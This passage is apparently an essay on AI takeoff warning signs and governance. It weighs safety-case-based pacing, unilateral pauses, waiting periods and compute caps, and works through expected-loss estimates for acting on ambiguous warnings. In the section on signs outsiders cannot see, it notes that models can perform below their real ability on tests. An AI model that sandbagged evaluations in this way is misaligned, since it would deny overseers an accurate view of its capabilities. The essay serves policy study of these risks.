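By late 2026, AI progress had given a good deal of warning. METR and Anthropic measured an acceleration in AI research while people still led most of it. Yudkowsky had expected that saying advanced AI was near would remain embarrassing until shortly before it arrived. Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic said openly in GovAI's September paper that it was near, so either Yudkowsky was wrong or advanced AI will arrive soon.

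His main prediction has held up better. There were many warning signs, and people argued about them. METR's analyses of Anthropic's progress gave estimates from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace, and Naam saw no acceleration.

All of this evidence comes from before AI can do research without people, and nobody has data on what happens afterwards. The evidence supports planning for early signs that are visible but ambiguous, but it gives much less reason to expect another sign just before the most dangerous stage.

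### Signs that outsiders can't see

Fermi once thought a nuclear chain reaction was impossible, but he had changed his mind by the time he built his reactor in a Chicago squash court. Almost everyone else still knew nothing of this, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima. Yudkowsky points out that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how close it is from average knowledge. A government can't act on a warning sign that is visible only inside the leading project.

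AI companies often use new models for their own research before they release them, as CSET heard at its workshop. If outsiders first see a model three months after the company started using it, and progress is four times as fast as it used to be, they are behind by what used to be a year of progress. Models can also perform below their real ability on tests, so a reassuring score doesn't rule out danger.

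Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, which could reveal such signs earlier. Lifland supports both measures, though he disagrees with much of Amodei's essay. The measures would help a government only if it saw the unredacted findings.

### Braking at the edge of a cliff

A visible warning sign can fail because nobody acts on it in time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes this argument against a popular plan under which a company must stop development if its safety case doesn't convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is shouldn't do this, because the brakes may not work as well as expected.

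To show that the problem is more than bad measurement, Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company could still get close to building a dangerous model, and a thief could then steal the model or the recipe for it. Other countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. Any stop would come at a time nobody had planned for, perhaps too late to negotiate an international agreement. A company that slows down now, at some sacrifice, gives rivals better evidence that it is serious.

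The plan could also make the danger harder to see. If a bad result stops development, a company has a reason to avoid releasing its models or running tests in which they might misbehave. The public would then know less about what the strongest models can do.

Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while the company pressed them to approve, so he expects dangerous work to continue with their official approval.

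Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes part of the difficulty. A safety engineer first defines a system's boundary and operating conditions, then gathers evidence that the system is safe in those conditions. This is manageable for a train's brakes but much harder for an AI agent that writes its own software, uses the internet and gets a different task every hour. Long argues that applying the usual methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about a safety case because they disagree about what counts as evidence.

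*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that companies are also bad at acting on ambiguous evidence. A conditional pause requires a company to decide whether the condition has been met, partly by guessing what its rivals will do. Irving thinks it could be easier to persuade one company to pause first, on terms that suit its own teams. That company would move its capability researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed.

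One answer to the cliff analogy is to brake earlier. Regulators could require a safety case before training instead of before deployment, and use the buffer rule to set the tripwire further from the danger. This would deal with much of the problem if regulators knew how long the response takes. They would still have to decide what counts as a convincing safety case.

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Westover's own organisation, gave another answer. Their best guess at the ideal regime was a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors. Unlike a simple cap on compute, this would reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computing power. But they put this option last in their sequence because it takes the longest to prepare and is easy to carry out badly. Their example limit, a 1% existential risk each month, would also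 allow a total risk of about one in six over an 18-month takeoff.

Westover also wants to develop a science of risk assessment, but he objects to waiting for that science before slowing down. In the meantime, he would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cut research compute to 10% or less of total spending at the end of 2026. These rules avoid arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous, but they would also hold back research if takeoff turned out to be slow.

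Amodei would combine a waiting period with a government power to block releases, internal use and training if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects bitter disputes over when to use that power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Westover's argument is therefore strong against relying only on a failed safety case to slow a company down, but much weaker against adding safety cases as a check on companies that a standing rule has already slowed.

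Sometimes the response is too slow even though everyone accepts the warning. New York's RAISE Act gave the companies it covers a year between its signing and the start of their duties. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports a scenario from GovAI's September paper in which a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. If it took six weeks, almost nine years of progress at the earlier pace would happen during a one-year delay. A company can stop a training run in hours, but a law or treaty has to be ready before the takeoff starts.

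### How reliable the response must be

We can use the earlier cost example to estimate how much delay and dispute a plan can tolerate. The example assumes a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and an indicator that detects 80% of fast takeoffs. Let q be the probability that the response to a correct warning works in time. A response that works costs 25, while one that fails ends in disaster and costs 100.

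A fast takeoff with a warning has a probability of 0.24, so it adds 0.24 × (25q + 100(1 − q)) = 24 − 18q to the expected loss. Missed takeoffs add 6 and false alarms 1.75. The adaptive plan therefore costs

24 − 18q + 6 + 1.75 = 31.75 − 18q.

Immediate restraint has an expected loss of 25, so the adaptive plan is better only if q, the probability that the response works, is above 0.375. If the response works half the time, the plan's expected loss is 22.75 and it is still the best choice. If the response works three times in ten, the plan's expected loss is 26.35, and the planner should have acted without waiting for a warning.

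The minimum value of q depends on how likely a fast takeoff is and how often the indicator misses one. The table compares the adaptive plan with the better of the two simple policies, proceeding regardless and restraint now:

| Probability of a fast takeoff | Better simple policy | Minimum q if the indicator misses 20% | If it misses 40% | If it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Proceed | 38% | 50% | 75% |
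| 20% | Proceed | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| 30% | Restrain now | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | Restrain now | 69% | 92% | Never worthwhile |
| 50% | Restrain now | 88% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

An adaptive plan is easiest to justify when the choice between proceeding and restraint is close, which here happens when the probability of a fast takeoff is near 25%. At 10%, a fast takeoff is unlikely enough that false alarms cancel more of the plan's benefit. At 50%, waiting for a warning is too risky unless institutions are very reliable.

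The plan's value depends on the share of fast takeoffs it stops. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, the plan has to stop 30% of them to match restraint now. Suppose 80% of fast takeoffs give a warning sign, evaluators detect 90% of those signs, decision-makers accept 70% of the detections, and the response is then fast enough 60% of the time. Each step works more often than not, but together they stop about 30% of fast takeoffs, so the plan is no better than restraint now.

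This comparison favors restraint now, because it assumes that early restraint always works. If early restraint fails in one fast takeoff out of ten, its cost rises to 27.25, and the adaptive plan needs a q of only 25%. A government that can't enforce a late pause may also struggle to enforce an early one, though it would have more time to correct its mistakes.

### Measures that work without a warning

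Starting some of the work now is one way to reduce the need for a warning. Yudkowsky asks what people should do if they learn that aliens will land in thirty years. He argues that someone who thinks it is too early to prepare should at least have a schedule of what to start and when, and that anyone without one is probably procrastinating. An adaptive plan is such a schedule, but it meets his challenge only if the slowest preparations begin immediately.

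Safety research is a good candidate for early commitment. In Gan's model, a frontier laboratory can commit a fixed share of its compute to safety before anyone knows how productive the research will be. It does almost as well as if it had waited to find out, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

A standing speed limit, such as a waiting period or a compute cap, also works before anyone agrees there is danger. It helps an adaptive plan mainly by giving people longer to argue and respond. In the example, a mild limit that costs 3 whatever happens is worthwhile if it raises q by more than 17 percentage points, since each point reduces the expected loss by 0.18. If it raised q from 30% to 70%, the total cost would fall from 26.35 to 22.15, and the adaptive plan would again be better than restraint now.

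Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, points out that two proposals published on 30 November would limit different things. Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast AI advances. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with the limit loosening as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their limit depends on measuring capability well, so it could fail if a model's ability is hidden or disputed. The waiting period mostly requires an honest record of when each model finished training and what the company used it for.

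Regulators can deal with disputes by making a stop the default, for example by granting permission that expires. In the chain of four steps above, this might raise the share of warnings that lead to action from 70% to 95%. But it would also stop more harmless work. If false alarms rose from 10% to 30% of slow takeoffs, the expected loss would rise from 25 to 26. If reviewers cleared up false alarms quickly, so that each caused a loss of 5 instead of 25, the expected loss would fall to about 22. Default stops are therefore most useful when they are short and easy to lift. They also need reviewers who are willing to refuse permission, so Westover's worry about pressure applies here too.

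Some safeguards work even without a warning. Secure model weights, constant monitoring of AI agents and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics can all reduce the damage from a danger that nobody recognised. If the plan stops only 30% of fast takeoffs, there is a 21% chance of a fast takeoff that it doesn't stop. Safeguards that cut the loss in those cases from 100 to 80 would save 4.2 on average, so they would be worth buying at any price below that.

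That figure holds only if the safeguards still work against much stronger AI. Security that keeps out today's criminals might fail against a system that is better at finding flaws than the people who designed the security. These safeguards make the most sense against theft, misuse and early accidents, and planners should not count on them to contain a superintelligence.

### The price of false alarms

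A planner who fears a late warning will want to sound the alarm early and often, but people may start to ignore alarms that are usually false. Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms are useful even though he can't remember ever leaving a building because of one and finding a real fire. One of his readers replied that he normally ignores them for that reason.

Suppose a response to a correct warning would work 70% of the time today, and each false alarm makes officials and companies a fifth less likely to respond successfully to the next warning. Then q falls to 56% after one false alarm, 45% after two and 36% after three. At 36%, q is just below the level the plan needs to be better than restraint now, even though neither the indicator nor the brakes have changed.

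Even a pause that works can damage credibility, because it may look like a mistake. If a company stops, fixes a dangerous flaw and continues, outsiders see only that no disaster happened.

Planners can limit this damage by stating the odds beforehand. In the basic example, a warning means a 77% chance of a fast takeoff, so almost one warning in four will be false even if everything works as designed. Officials who announce that figure, and publish what they found after each pause, can recover from a false alarm more easily than officials who said a catastrophe was coming.

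The first response should also cause little disruption. People put up with fire alarms because leaving a building takes a few minutes and they have practised it since school. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that society could train itself to react to a chosen AI advance in the same way, even if the choice is partly arbitrary. An early, doubtful sign could prompt a company to run a drill, hold a confidential briefing and halt its riskiest experiments for two days. If the sign turned out to be false, the company would have lost two days and learned whether its procedure for halting experiments works.
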